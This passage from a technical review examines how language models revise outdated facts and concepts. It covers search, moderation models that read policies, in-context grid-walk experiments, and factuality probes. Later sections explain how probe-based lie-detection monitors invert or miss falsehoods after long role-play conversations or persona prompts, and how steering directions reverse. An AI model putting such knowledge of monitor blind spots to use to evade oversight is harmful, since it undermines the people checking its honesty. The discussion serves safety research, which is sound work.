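Walters and colleagues tested what happens after a successful search. They collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any model in the study. The facts include athletes' clubs, deaths, company revenues and warnings on drug labels. As controls, they used about 120 facts that had not changed, such as the clubs of players who had not moved. For nearly every fact, each model received the same ten search results, which always included a page with the correct answer. Every prompt gave the date.

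The models answered direct questions and checked fact sheets in which one line was out of date and the rest were true. The researchers called a citation unfaithful if the cited page contradicted the answer.

| Model | Direct questions answered correctly | Outdated line missed | Unfaithful citations | Unfaithful citations, control facts | Searches with no page opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.8% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 9.9% |
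| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 17.4% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 22.4% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| gemma-4-31b | 92.0% | 13.0% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 64.6% |
| gemma-4-31b, with reasoning | 89.6% | 3.7% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 56.5% |
| qwen3-8b | 85.8% | 33.1% | 9.4% | 4.0% | 76.0% |

Search made every model 27 to 42 percentage points more accurate at judging whether a single claim was correct.

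The remaining errors were more common when a model relied on snippets. Across all models, 6.4% of answers were stale when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. When Luna used OpenAI's own search, it opened no page in 53.6% of cases, far more than in the controlled test, and 2.6% of its answers had an unfaithful citation. In 27 of the 33 cases where a model gave a stale answer to a direct question and cited a source, the source contradicted the answer, so a user who followed the link would usually have found the mistake.

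The two gpt-oss models nearly always opened a page but still missed the outdated line in roughly a fifth of the fact sheets. This may be partly because the question comes before a long stretch of retrieved text. Repeating the question after each opened page corrected 41 of 157 failed checks.

### Poor search or a rigid concept?

An outdated answer after a search doesn't show that a model's concept is rigid, because the model may not have opened a page with good evidence against its old belief.

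Walters and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that helps to separate rigidity from poor search. They presented three models with 50 claims that an athlete still played for a former club, and counted how often each model endorsed the claim. (Some totals are below 50 because a model returned an empty reply.)

| Model | No evidence | Current page in the prompt | Ten search results |
|---|---|---|---|
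| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 | 11 of 47 |
| qwen3-8b | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 | 16 of 49 |

Gemma's knowledge was out of date, but evidence could correct it. It endorsed half the old claims when given no evidence and none when given the page. In all 14 of its failures with search, it hadn't opened a page. Qwen, however, endorsed more old claims after reading than before. It more likely picked up the old club from the text, because a page about a transferred player also names his former clubs. A failure to revise what it remembered wouldn't explain the increase well. But the prompts allowed models to reply that they couldn't verify a claim, so Qwen may have held some old beliefs without endorsing them.

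The researchers also examined the internals of these three models as they chose between the two clubs. In the failures, the page raised the new club's score but lowered the old club's much less than in the successes. This is weaker evidence of rigidity than it seems, because the prompts in that experiment contained a line stating the old club as fact, so the old answer had support from the text as well as from the weights.

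Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) diagnosed failures more systematically in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 48.6% of their 144 questions on fast-changing subjects without search and 70.1% with it. For each failure, they checked whether the search results contained the necessary evidence and, if not, whether the query or the search engine was the cause. They then ran the model again on the right documents alone. If it still failed, they classified the failure as an error of interpretation. If it succeeded but failed again when they put the other documents back, they classified the failure as a distraction.

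In the failures they reviewed, something went wrong after retrieval in 88.9% of cases for GPT-5.4 and in all cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A bad query or search contributed to 27.8% and 23.1% respectively, and a failure can count in both categories. The main cause was distraction rather than rigidity. A model that answers correctly when given only the right documents can give up its earlier belief, so its failure was in choosing among documents that disagreed. Some interpretation errors might reflect rigidity, but the test can't distinguish a model that rejects the evidence from one that misreads a table.

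In tests by Hu and colleagues, outdated documents were among the easier distractions for models to handle. GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8% with only the right documents and 64.6% with outdated ones added. It scored 55.6% when some of the extra documents answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world. Its score fell to 34.0% when the researchers added fabricated and misdated documents and hid the web addresses. Models also relied heavily on a document's stated source. Swapping the sources of true and false documents, without changing their contents, lowered scores by 23.6 points.

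Poor search can be worse than no search. With two third-party search tools, GPT-5.4 scored 36.1% and 41.0%, both below its score without search. Some apparent failures were due to errors in the answer key. Hu and colleagues checked these errors and found that 76% were answers that had gone out of date.

To show that a belief is rigid, researchers need to know what the model believed before it saw the evidence. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked seven models whether a claim was true, and treated a model as confident if it gave the same verdict every time. They then supplied accurate evidence and counted how often a wrong verdict changed. Confident errors changed only 25% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. Every model corrected its uncertain errors more often than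 its confident ones. DeepSeek-v3 corrected 67% of its uncertain errors and 41% of its confident ones, though for Mistral-7B the difference was tiny.

These are the clearest signs of rigidity in this group of studies, but the models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Five of the seven models were more likely to accept news than to revise old errors. After seeing the evidence, Llama3-8B accepted 95% of the claims about recent events that it had confidently rejected, but corrected only 31% of its confident errors about older matters. However, all the claims about recent events were true, so a model that agrees with whatever it reads would get them all right. Llama3-8B tended to agree even when the researchers gave it false evidence, keeping a correct and confident verdict only 30% of the time, compared with 72% for DeepSeek-v3. A model can therefore seem open to correction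 because it is easy to mislead. But a model can accept corrections without being easy to mislead, since the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 was better than the 8-billion one at both accepting true evidence and resisting false evidence.

### Classifiers that read the rules

A developer can supply a concept the same way as a fact, by putting a written definition in the prompt. This suits content moderation because platforms often revise their rules.

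Developers train a traditional moderation classifier on thousands of examples that people have labelled under a policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It infers the boundary from the examples, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in versions with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights. This model takes both a policy and a piece of content as input and returns a verdict with its reasoning, so a developer can change the rule by editing the policy.

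Including the policy in the input has the same effect as adding a date to a question. A traditional classifier estimates $P_t(y\mid x)$, and a new policy makes its estimate wrong. If the policy $\pi$ is part of the input, the model estimates $P(y\mid x,\pi)$ instead. The correct verdict on a post under a given policy doesn't change when the platform adopts another policy, so there is no concept drift, at least as long as the policy's words keep their meanings.

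*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal OpenAI test in which each model received several policies at once and had to match the reference labels on all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46.3% of the items and the smaller on 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the models OpenAI built them from and 43.2% for its much larger gpt-5-thinking. Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool, reached 52.2%. On two easier public datasets, gpt-oss-safeguard had F1 scores of about 83 and 80 out of 100.

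The same report says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy. Reasoning is also slow. *LPG* (2026), a paper on faster moderation models, reports that models that write out their reasoning are more than ten times slower. OpenAI limits the computation by using small classifiers to select content that deserves a closer look, but safety reasoning has still taken as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches. OpenAI also warns that the written reasoning may not reflect the policy the model was asked to apply.

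*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which models read the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and judged 1,000 random posts. Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of the posts that human reviewers considered violations, while Bluesky's own system caught 12%. Gemini raised more false alarms, as 45% of the posts it flagged were acceptable and none of those Bluesky flagged were, but its F1 score was higher, at 0.60 against 0.22. Only about 27 posts were violations, so the exact figures are uncertain. Reading the full policy slowed the open model gemma4 only moderately, to about 49 posts a minute from 61 when it had only the names and short descriptions of the categories.

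A model can give good verdicts without following the policy, because most posts are acceptable or unacceptable under any sensible rules. In the Bluesky test, 95% to 96% of each model's verdicts stayed the same however much of the policy Majumdar and colleagues supplied. When they asked gemma4 to cite the rules behind its decisions, it never cited about half of the 177 rules. Supplying the policy's details still changed verdicts in doubtful cases, which roughly halved the share of random posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to a quarter.

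In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test that models can do well on only by using the policy. They paired each of 265 images with several policies, so that nearly every image was acceptable under some and forbidden under others. For example, a medical site might allow nudity that a family site would block. A model earns points on their policy-shift score (0 to 100) only if its verdict changes correctly when the policy does. Llama Guard 4, a specialised moderation model, scored 1.6, while GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Gemini 3 Flash 50.6. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but a policy-shift score of 2.4, probably because it blocked almost everything.

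Song and colleagues then trained a model with 7 billion weights to pay attention to the policy. They used pairs of prompts with the same image, one with a policy that blocks it ($q^+$) and one with a policy that permits it ($q^-$), and added a penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=\max\bigl(0,\;m-[s(q^+)-s(q^-)]\bigr),$$

where $s$ is the model's score for the verdict "unsafe" and $m$ is the gap the researchers want. A model that ignores the policy gives both prompts the same score and incurs the full penalty $m$. The trained model reached a policy-shift score of 72.1 overall and 70.4 on policies it had not met in training. Training had made it more responsive to new definitions, whereas training on a fixed set of categories seems to do the opposite. On the random Bluesky posts, Meta's Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14 against 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and giving it the full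 policy did not close the gap.

### New rules in old words

Rewriting a policy changes the rule immediately, but the model still interprets the policy's words using the concepts it learned in training. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), a paper on classifying texts for social science, uses the term "background concept" for the meaning a label has before a researcher gives it a special definition. If the definition of "protest" refers to a "public gathering", the model has to rely on its learned concept of "public" to apply it.

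Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested whether models follow a label's learned meaning or a definition given in the prompt. They shuffled definitions among labels, so that "rally", for instance, might be defined as a different kind of event. When Mistral-7B sorted news reports of protests into eight categories, it kept the original label 55.8% of the time and followed the new definition 10.8% of the time, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. On two other datasets it followed the new definitions in 12.9% and 3.2% of cases. Further training on correctly labelled examples made the models favour the original labels more every time. Worked examples had more influence than definitions, and models followed the shuffled scheme far more often when the prompt included examples relabelled to match it.

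Shuffling is a harsh test, though. A reader who found the definition of a march under "rally" might reasonably assume a clerical error. Real revisions usually move a boundary, as the astronomers did with "planet", and Mishra and colleagues say they didn't test new boundaries. The models they tested were also small. Earlier results were more mixed. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which LLaMA-3 followed three definitions in all six ways of assigning them to three labels. But across four collections, they found the models' use of definitions "neither guaranteed nor consistent", and GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer when a definition contradicted its label.

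For many uses, it doesn't matter whether a model keeps its old concept, as long as its answers are right. The European limit for lead in workers' blood is a number, and a model that reads the new number in its prompt can apply it without revising its concept of lead poisoning. Human moderators also interpret a new policy using concepts they already have. A developer who runs a moderation system knows which definition matters and can supply it with every post, so the unchanged weights are a minor inconvenience.

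The objection is much stronger for a general assistant, because nobody knows in advance which stale concept a question will involve. Suppose a model with a 2005 cutoff reads the astronomers' resolution and correctly answers that there are eight planets. In the next conversation, a teacher asks it to write a rhyme for remembering the planets' names. The request doesn't look like a question about current events, so the model may not search, in which case it will include Pluto.

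## How context changes a concept inside the model

A frozen model has revised its concept of a planet only if the context changes how it relates planets to other things, and it uses the new relations when a later question depends on them. A change in its activations at the word "planet" isn't enough, because these will differ between the astronomers' resolution and an article about gardening. Researchers have tested both conditions with artificial word games. They have found a different problem in long conversations, where a model's representations can change sharply even though it has read no good evidence for the change.

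### Familiar words on an unfamiliar map

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid, an arrangement that the language model Llama-3.1-8B couldn't have learned in training. They then generated a random walk over the grid, moving at each step to a word directly above, below, left or right, and recorded each word reached. The model received only this list (apple, bird, milk, sand, sun and so on) and had to predict the next word. Its score was the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours on the grid.

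The researchers averaged the model's activations for each word over the latest stretch of the walk. They plotted the averages using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. After a long enough walk, the plot of the first two components looked like the grid. They repeated the experiment with words arranged in a ring. In an early layer, "apple" and "orange" were close together, as expected for two fruits, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as they were on the ring.

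A plot can flatter a hypothesis, so Park and colleagues also measured the fit with a quantity called Dirichlet energy. If $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, the energy is

$$E=\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2,$$

counting each pair of neighbours once. (Their own formula counts each pair in both orders, which only doubles the result.) Low energy means that words next to each other on the map are close together in the activations.

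If three words form a line, a–b–c, and each activation is a single number, then activations of 0, 3 and 1 give an energy of $(0-3)^2+(3-1)^2=13$. Activations of 0, 1 and 2 give $1+1=2$. But energy also falls if all the activations shrink towards one point, so researchers often divide it by the sum of squared differences over all pairs, not just neighbours. The first arrangement then scores $13/14$, or 0.93, and the second scores $2/6$, or 0.33. Three words at equal distances from one another would score 0.67.

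As the walk got longer, the model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then, at a certain length, much faster. The energy fell as the walk grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy sped up. Larger grids needed longer walks to reach that point. Park and colleagues suggest that the model needs to have seen enough links to join the words into one connected map, though they call the analogy with similar transitions in physics loose.

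They also checked whether the layout affected the model's predictions. They changed the activations for the last word so that its first two components matched those of a different word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% when they changed nothing. Matching three components instead of two raised the figure to 68%.

A model can easily learn a new arrangement of unrelated words, since ordinary text doesn't determine whether "sand" belongs next to "math". The days of the week are a harder test because the model already represents them in a circle. Park and colleagues shuffled the days into a new ring and showed the model pairs of new neighbours. The first two principal components of the model's representations kept the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, the model's predictions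 soon stopped following the calendar, and they followed the new order once the model had seen enough pairs.

The model had added a second order to the days while keeping the first. A researcher who looked only at the two main components would have concluded that the model had learned nothing from the shuffled week. Keeping both orders is right for a game that lasts a few pages, because Tuesday still follows Monday everywhere else. It would also suit a word such as "tweet" that gains a new sense, but not a change of criterion like the 2006 vote that reclassified Pluto. If the model's activations for Pluto behaved as they did for the weekdays, the old classification might remain more prominent than the new one.

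### A map or a by-product?

A simpler process based on induction circuits could explain both the correct predictions and the picture of the grid. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied these circuits in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction circuit applies the rule that if "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the text, it is likely to do so again. In a random walk, every word that has followed "apple" is one of its neighbours, so a model can produce valid predictions by repeating a word that followed the current one earlier, without a map of the grid.

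The circuit consists of two kinds of attention head, the parts of a network that move information between positions in the text. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the position after it. Induction heads use that information to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current word. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, switched off heads of each kind in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and measured the model's accuracy on the grid.

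| Heads switched off | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 chosen at random from the other heads | 0.85 |
| 4 strongest induction heads | 0.60 |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 0.40 |
| 2 strongest previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 0.30 |

With the 32 induction heads off, the plot still showed the grid, although accuracy had more than halved. With the previous-token heads off, the grid fell apart. Arditi concludes that the grid is a side effect of those heads. They mix each word's representation with that of the word before it, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, the representation of word $i$ becomes something like

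$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}e_j,$$

where $e_i$ is the original vector for the word and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. When Arditi applied this step once to 16 random vectors, a plot of the results showed a clear grid.

The line a–b–c shows why. Its three words start as vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, as random vectors with thousands of entries nearly are. Mixing adds to each vector the average of its neighbours, giving $\tilde a=a+b$, $\tilde c=c+b$ and $\tilde b=b+\tfrac12(a+c)$, which is exactly halfway between $\tilde a$ and $\tilde c$. This averaging alone puts the three words on a straight line in the right order and lowers the energy ratio from 0.67 to 0.33.

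As Arditi acknowledges, this explanation doesn't account for why the grid becomes visible only after a long walk, even though previous-token heads are active from the first words of a text. The toy calculation also ignores most of what a network does between one layer and the next.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that the model both recalls which words followed which and infers the overall structure. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a mixture of walks, some from a grid and some from a ring. When the two used the same 16 words in equal measure, both layouts appeared in the activations at once, in directions at right angles. They had expected recall alone to produce a single blend. They then copied the activations at the last word of a grid text into a run on a ring text. Doing this in the later layers transferred the preference for grid neighbours almost completely.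 The model even favoured pairs of words that had never appeared together in the ring text.

That last result is less decisive than it looks, because the copied activations came from a walk of 1,400 words over a grid with only 24 links. The model had almost certainly seen those pairs during the walk, so the activations could have contained a list of remembered successors instead of a map. In the paper's own measurements, the normalised energy for the ring also rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the model learned it, when it should have fallen. There is good evidence that induction circuits account for much of the model's performance on this task, and weaker evidence that a map of the whole grid also contributes.

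Grid walks may not be typical of how context changes a model, either. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply the path of Gemma 2 27B's activations bends from one word to the next. In grid walks, longer contexts made the path straighter and the model's predictions improved. When the context was a series of questions with answers, straightening didn't correlate with whether the model solved the task. They conclude that in-context learning involves several processes. Findings about grid walks may therefore be weak evidence of how a model takes in a written definition.

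### New structure that the model doesn't use

A model that relies on recall should do badly when a task requires more than naming a neighbour. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three sizes of Gemma 3 and on OLMo 2 13B. The paper calls a representation inert for a given task if researchers can decode it from the activations but it has no causal effect on the model's response.

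The first experiment changed only where the walk appeared. In the prefilled condition, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the instruction condition, the walk was in the user's message, which asked for the next word, so a few formatting markers came between the walk and the answer. The models reliably named a neighbour in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instruction condition, even with longer walks. Yet their activations encoded the layout as well in the instruction condition as in the prefilled one, and if anything slightly better.

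An induction circuit would produce this pattern. In the prefilled condition, the input ends with a word from the walk, and the model only has to repeat what followed that word earlier. In the instruction condition, the input ends with a formatting marker, which never occurred in the walk.

The second experiment, called adaptive world modelling, required the model to use the map. After the walk, the model was given several examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two steps below it, and then a new word to pair. On the four-by-four grid, the models were right about 40% of the time for both one-step and two-step rules. The one-step result is poor, since picking a neighbour at random would be right 33% of the time. The two-step result is stronger, because the walk never puts those pairs side by side and guessing among all 16 words would be right about 6% of the time.

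To check whether the models could work out the rule, Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a list of each word's coordinates. Some models then exceeded 75%, so much of the difficulty lay in using a map they had to infer. The activations support this conclusion. Words in the examples of the rule encoded the grid less faithfully than the same words in the walk, as if the model had partly returned to their ordinary meanings.

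Lepori and colleagues also gave walks of 1,500 words to four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models scored at or near 100% when the prompt gave the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, though the marking didn't require them to place any word correctly. Telling the models the size of the grid improved their scores, but not to 100%. Newer versions have since replaced all four models, so these failures don't establish a limit on current systems.

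More recent work suggests that whether a representation is inert depends on what else is in the context. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Gemma 4 and Ministral 3. Before the test, they showed each model up to 32 worked cases. Each case had its own walk, examples of the rule and answers, with the words in different places every time, so the model couldn't copy answers between cases. Accuracy rose with the number of cases, even when the cases used a differently shaped map.

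One might expect the worked cases to have improved the model's map, but they didn't. Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe that reduces each word's activation $h$ to a few coordinates, $z=W^\top h$, and estimates the probability that words $u$ and $v$ are neighbours as

$$p_{u,v}=\sigma\left(\beta-\lVert z_u-z_v\rVert^2\right),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $W$ and $\beta$ are learned. A new probe for each number of worked cases recovered the map about equally well every time. But a probe trained with worked cases in the context failed on activations from a context without them. The map had moved to different directions in the activations. Erasing it also did more harm to the model's predictions when there were worked cases, compared with erasing random directions of the same number.

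The model therefore had much the same map throughout, but used it more when given worked examples. Matsutani and colleagues say the improvement also has other causes, such as the model ruling out words already used in the examples. Anyone relying on the original probe would have reported that the map had vanished just when it became useful. The drifting neurons of the maze-running mice can also lead observers to mistake a change in the code for a change in the content, but here a few pages of text are enough to cause that mistake.

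The clearest lesson for correcting a stale concept is to state the new structure outright. A model given a walk over a grid has to infer the relations, and it often can't use what it has inferred. The astronomers' resolution is more like the list of coordinates, because it gives the three conditions in words. This need not conflict with the finding by Mishra and colleagues that worked examples changed a model's labels more than definitions did, because their examples showed the new labels directly, whereas a random walk never shows the answer to a two-step question.

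### A factuality probe that inverts

All these experiments give the model information it should use. A conversation can also change a model's representations when they should stay the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, using a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B.

They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and gave the model each question with "Yes" as its answer and again with "No". They recorded the activations at the answer and trained a linear probe to tell factual answers from false ones. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, with higher scores meaning more factual, the margin over a set of questions is

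$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\left[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\right],$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer and $a_i^{-}$ the false one. Suppose the probe gives "No" a score of 2 on the question about sound and "Yes" a score of −1. The question then adds 3 to the margin. If the scores trade places, it subtracts 3. A conversation that lowers both scores equally leaves the margin alone, so a negative margin means that the probe ranks false answers above true ones.

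The first test of the probe used a prompt in which a user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, followed by two examples. The model gave opposite answers, accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin turned negative. A similar probe for ethics also inverted. Both probes had apparently learned to detect something like "the answer that is appropriate here", which in ordinary contexts is also the true or ethical one.

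Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day contexts, always labelling the answers according to the facts. This required a direction that tracked the truth even when the model's behaviour had reversed. They used this probe for the remaining experiments.

They then gave Gemma two long conversations, presented as though it had taken part in them. One was a published exchange in which a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. After each conversation, the probe still ranked the answers to general science questions correctly, but the margin turned negative on questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way.

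| Questions | Correct with no prior text | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakras result is stronger than the consciousness result. Scoring the consciousness questions requires treating "no" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?", and philosophers would dispute that.

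The inversion also appeared when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying a script. The 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 showed a somewhat weaker inversion and the 4-billion version almost none, perhaps because the smallest model is worse at using a long context. The opposite-day result also held in Qwen3 14B, but that model answered the consciousness questions at about chance to begin with, so there was nothing to invert.

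The form of the text affected the probe's readings more than its subject did. The readings hardly changed when the user asked for a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun and the model wrote one. A story about a language model that had the tested model's name and became conscious changed them more, but still much less than the conversations did.

### Belief, role or faulty probe?

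The readings changed back too easily for the conversation to have changed what the model believes, since someone who had come to believe in chakras wouldn't drop the idea so quickly. Lampinen and colleagues had the model read a script in which two copies of a language model argue over whether they are conscious, and the readings swung back and forth as the model took each side. After the chakras conversation, they added one exchange in which the user says that the model has been under evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. This reversed much of the fall in the margin, but not all of it. A change in belief would have been the most alarming explanation and a clear case of an unstable concept, because a chat about chakras contains no evidence that they have spiritual power.

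They favour the explanation that the model is playing a role and its representations fit whichever role it has at the moment. This would explain the argument between the two copies. It would also explain why stories have a weak effect, since the model is narrating them rather than playing a character. The explanation also weakens the criticism that the representations are unstable. A user who gets a model to play a role has, in a way, asked for answers in character, and the model may still be able to give the right answer once the role ends.

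A separate study of role-play also provides evidence against changed belief, though it found much smaller changes in the probe's scores. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They probed it with false claims that the person would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. The model identified itself as the character every time when its prompt told it whom to play. The probe scored the character's false beliefs slightly higher than other false claims on the same topics, but still classified them as false.

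The model's behaviour was consistent with the probe's results. Sturgeon and colleagues presented one of the character's false beliefs as if the model had said it, then objected that many experts disagree. Even after further training on 300 answers in character, the model defended such claims only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims that the character would also have accepted. The probe could detect a deeper change. When the researchers trained the model on bad medical advice, which makes a model misbehave far outside medicine, false claims about historical atrocities moved more than a quarter of the way from the false region to the true one. That model defended false claims 56% of the time.

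Role-play inverted the probe in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments but barely moved it in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments. The placement of the text may be part of the reason, since Lampinen and colleagues put the answer in the model's own reply, while Sturgeon and colleagues put each claim in the user's message. Placement can't be the whole reason, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they rescored the claims as part of the model's reply. The two groups also used different models and trained their probes on different data. A long conversation in which the model appears to have argued for a view may also have more effect than an instruction to play Darwin. Running both probes on the same conversations would help to decide between these explanations.

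A third possibility is that the probe never measured factuality. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception, using 8,916 answers from three models, including Gemma 3 27B and the newer Gemma 4 31B. Some answers came from the ordinary assistant and others from personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed to flag the personas' falsehoods. They did worst when the true and false answers followed the same persona prompt, because they could no longer use the prompt to tell the answers apart.

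Von Klinski and colleagues built three tests to find out what the probes were detecting instead. In each test, truth and a possible substitute for it would produce opposite probe results.

- **Likelihood.** The earlier examples in the prompt contain wrong answers, so that the model is more likely to give a wrong answer next.
- **The persona's belief.** The prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13.
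- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer comes in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets.

All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on simple facts, including some answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three and best separated the personas' falsehoods from the truth.

These tests suggest that Lampinen and colleagues' improved probe may have been tracking what the current speaker believes. Opposite day makes the false answer both likely and compliant, so training on it should have broken the probe's dependence on likelihood and compliance. It would not have broken a dependence on the speaker's beliefs, because someone playing opposite day still knows the true answer and says the reverse. The speaker's beliefs differ from the facts only when the speaker is a character who believes in chakras.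 A probe that tracks the speaker's beliefs would therefore fit every training example and invert after the chakras conversation.

If so, the role-play and faulty-probe explanations are largely the same, because the model represents what its current character believes and the researchers had labelled that representation "factuality". The new probe's success suggests that the activations also retain the ordinary assistant's answer, at least when a short prompt sets up the persona. Long conversations are a harder case, and von Klinski and colleagues collected persona answers only to single questions.

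### Fixed probes in a changing context

Some safety proposals would use a probe to monitor a model and raise an alarm when the model outputs a statement that it represents as false. The cause of the inversion determines how it affects such a monitor. If the model's beliefs have changed, the probe is working, but the alarm won't go off because the model believes its own false statements, and only an outside check on the facts can catch them. If the model is playing a role, the monitor needs to either read the assistant's usual answer or detect that the model has left its usual role. If the probe learned to detect something other than truth, its developers need training data that separates truth from whatever usually accompanies it, which von Klinski and colleagues tried to provide.

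A careful operator could easily miss this failure, because the obvious way to check a probe in the middle of a conversation is to test it on undisputed facts. After the chakras conversation, the probe would have passed that test while ranking the answers about chakras in the wrong order. A useful check needs questions with known answers on the conversation's subject, and a monitor that runs across millions of conversations can't have those ready in advance. Adding opposite day to the training data fixed the probe's failure in that context but left it vulnerable to others, so adding one more context isn't a general solution either.

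Steering, which shifts a model's activations along a fixed direction to change its behaviour, has a similar weakness. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions asked without prior text. After the chakras conversation, the same direction made "No" more likely. It worked as intended after the consciousness conversation, so success in one long context doesn't guarantee success in another. The steering experiments used activations from just before the answer, while the factuality probe used activations at the answer itself, so they don't show whether the direction that inverted in the probe affects what the model says.

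Sparse autoencoders may have the same problem. They approximate each activation as a sum of a few features from a large fixed dictionary, $h\approx\sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly it is present. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. The label stays accurate only if $d_i$ means the same thing at the end of a conversation as it did in those texts. Lampinen and colleagues warn that it may not, but they didn't run a sparse autoencoder on their conversations. The dictionary might contain separate features for what is true and for what the current character believes, in which case the labels could stay accurate after a change of role that inverts a single probe.

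## Retraining, forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn

A correction in the context window lasts only until the conversation ends. Training on new data can make a correction last because it changes the weights, but the weights behind an outdated concept also support many others, which the training can damage. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common way to avoid this, discarding the old network and training a new one from scratch on the old and new data together. For a large language model, that can cost millions of dollars each time.

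Continual learning avoids that expense by training the same network further as new data arrive, which is how He and colleagues made the yearly versions of ChronoBERT. The difficulty is preserving what the network learned earlier (stability) while keeping it able to learn (plasticity), a trade-off known as the stability–plasticity dilemma. Freezing the weights preserves everything the network has learned but prevents it from learning more. If every new batch of data can change the weights freely, the network can go on learning, at least for a while, but it retains little of what it learned before.

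A network can fail on either side, and the failures need different tests. Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of earlier learning when a network trains on new data, so the tester asks the old questions again after the new training. Loss of plasticity is a decline in the ability to learn, so the tester gives the network a new task and measures how well it learns it. (Whether a model ought to go on learning after its release is also a question of safety, which these tests don't address.)

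### How new training overwrites old learning

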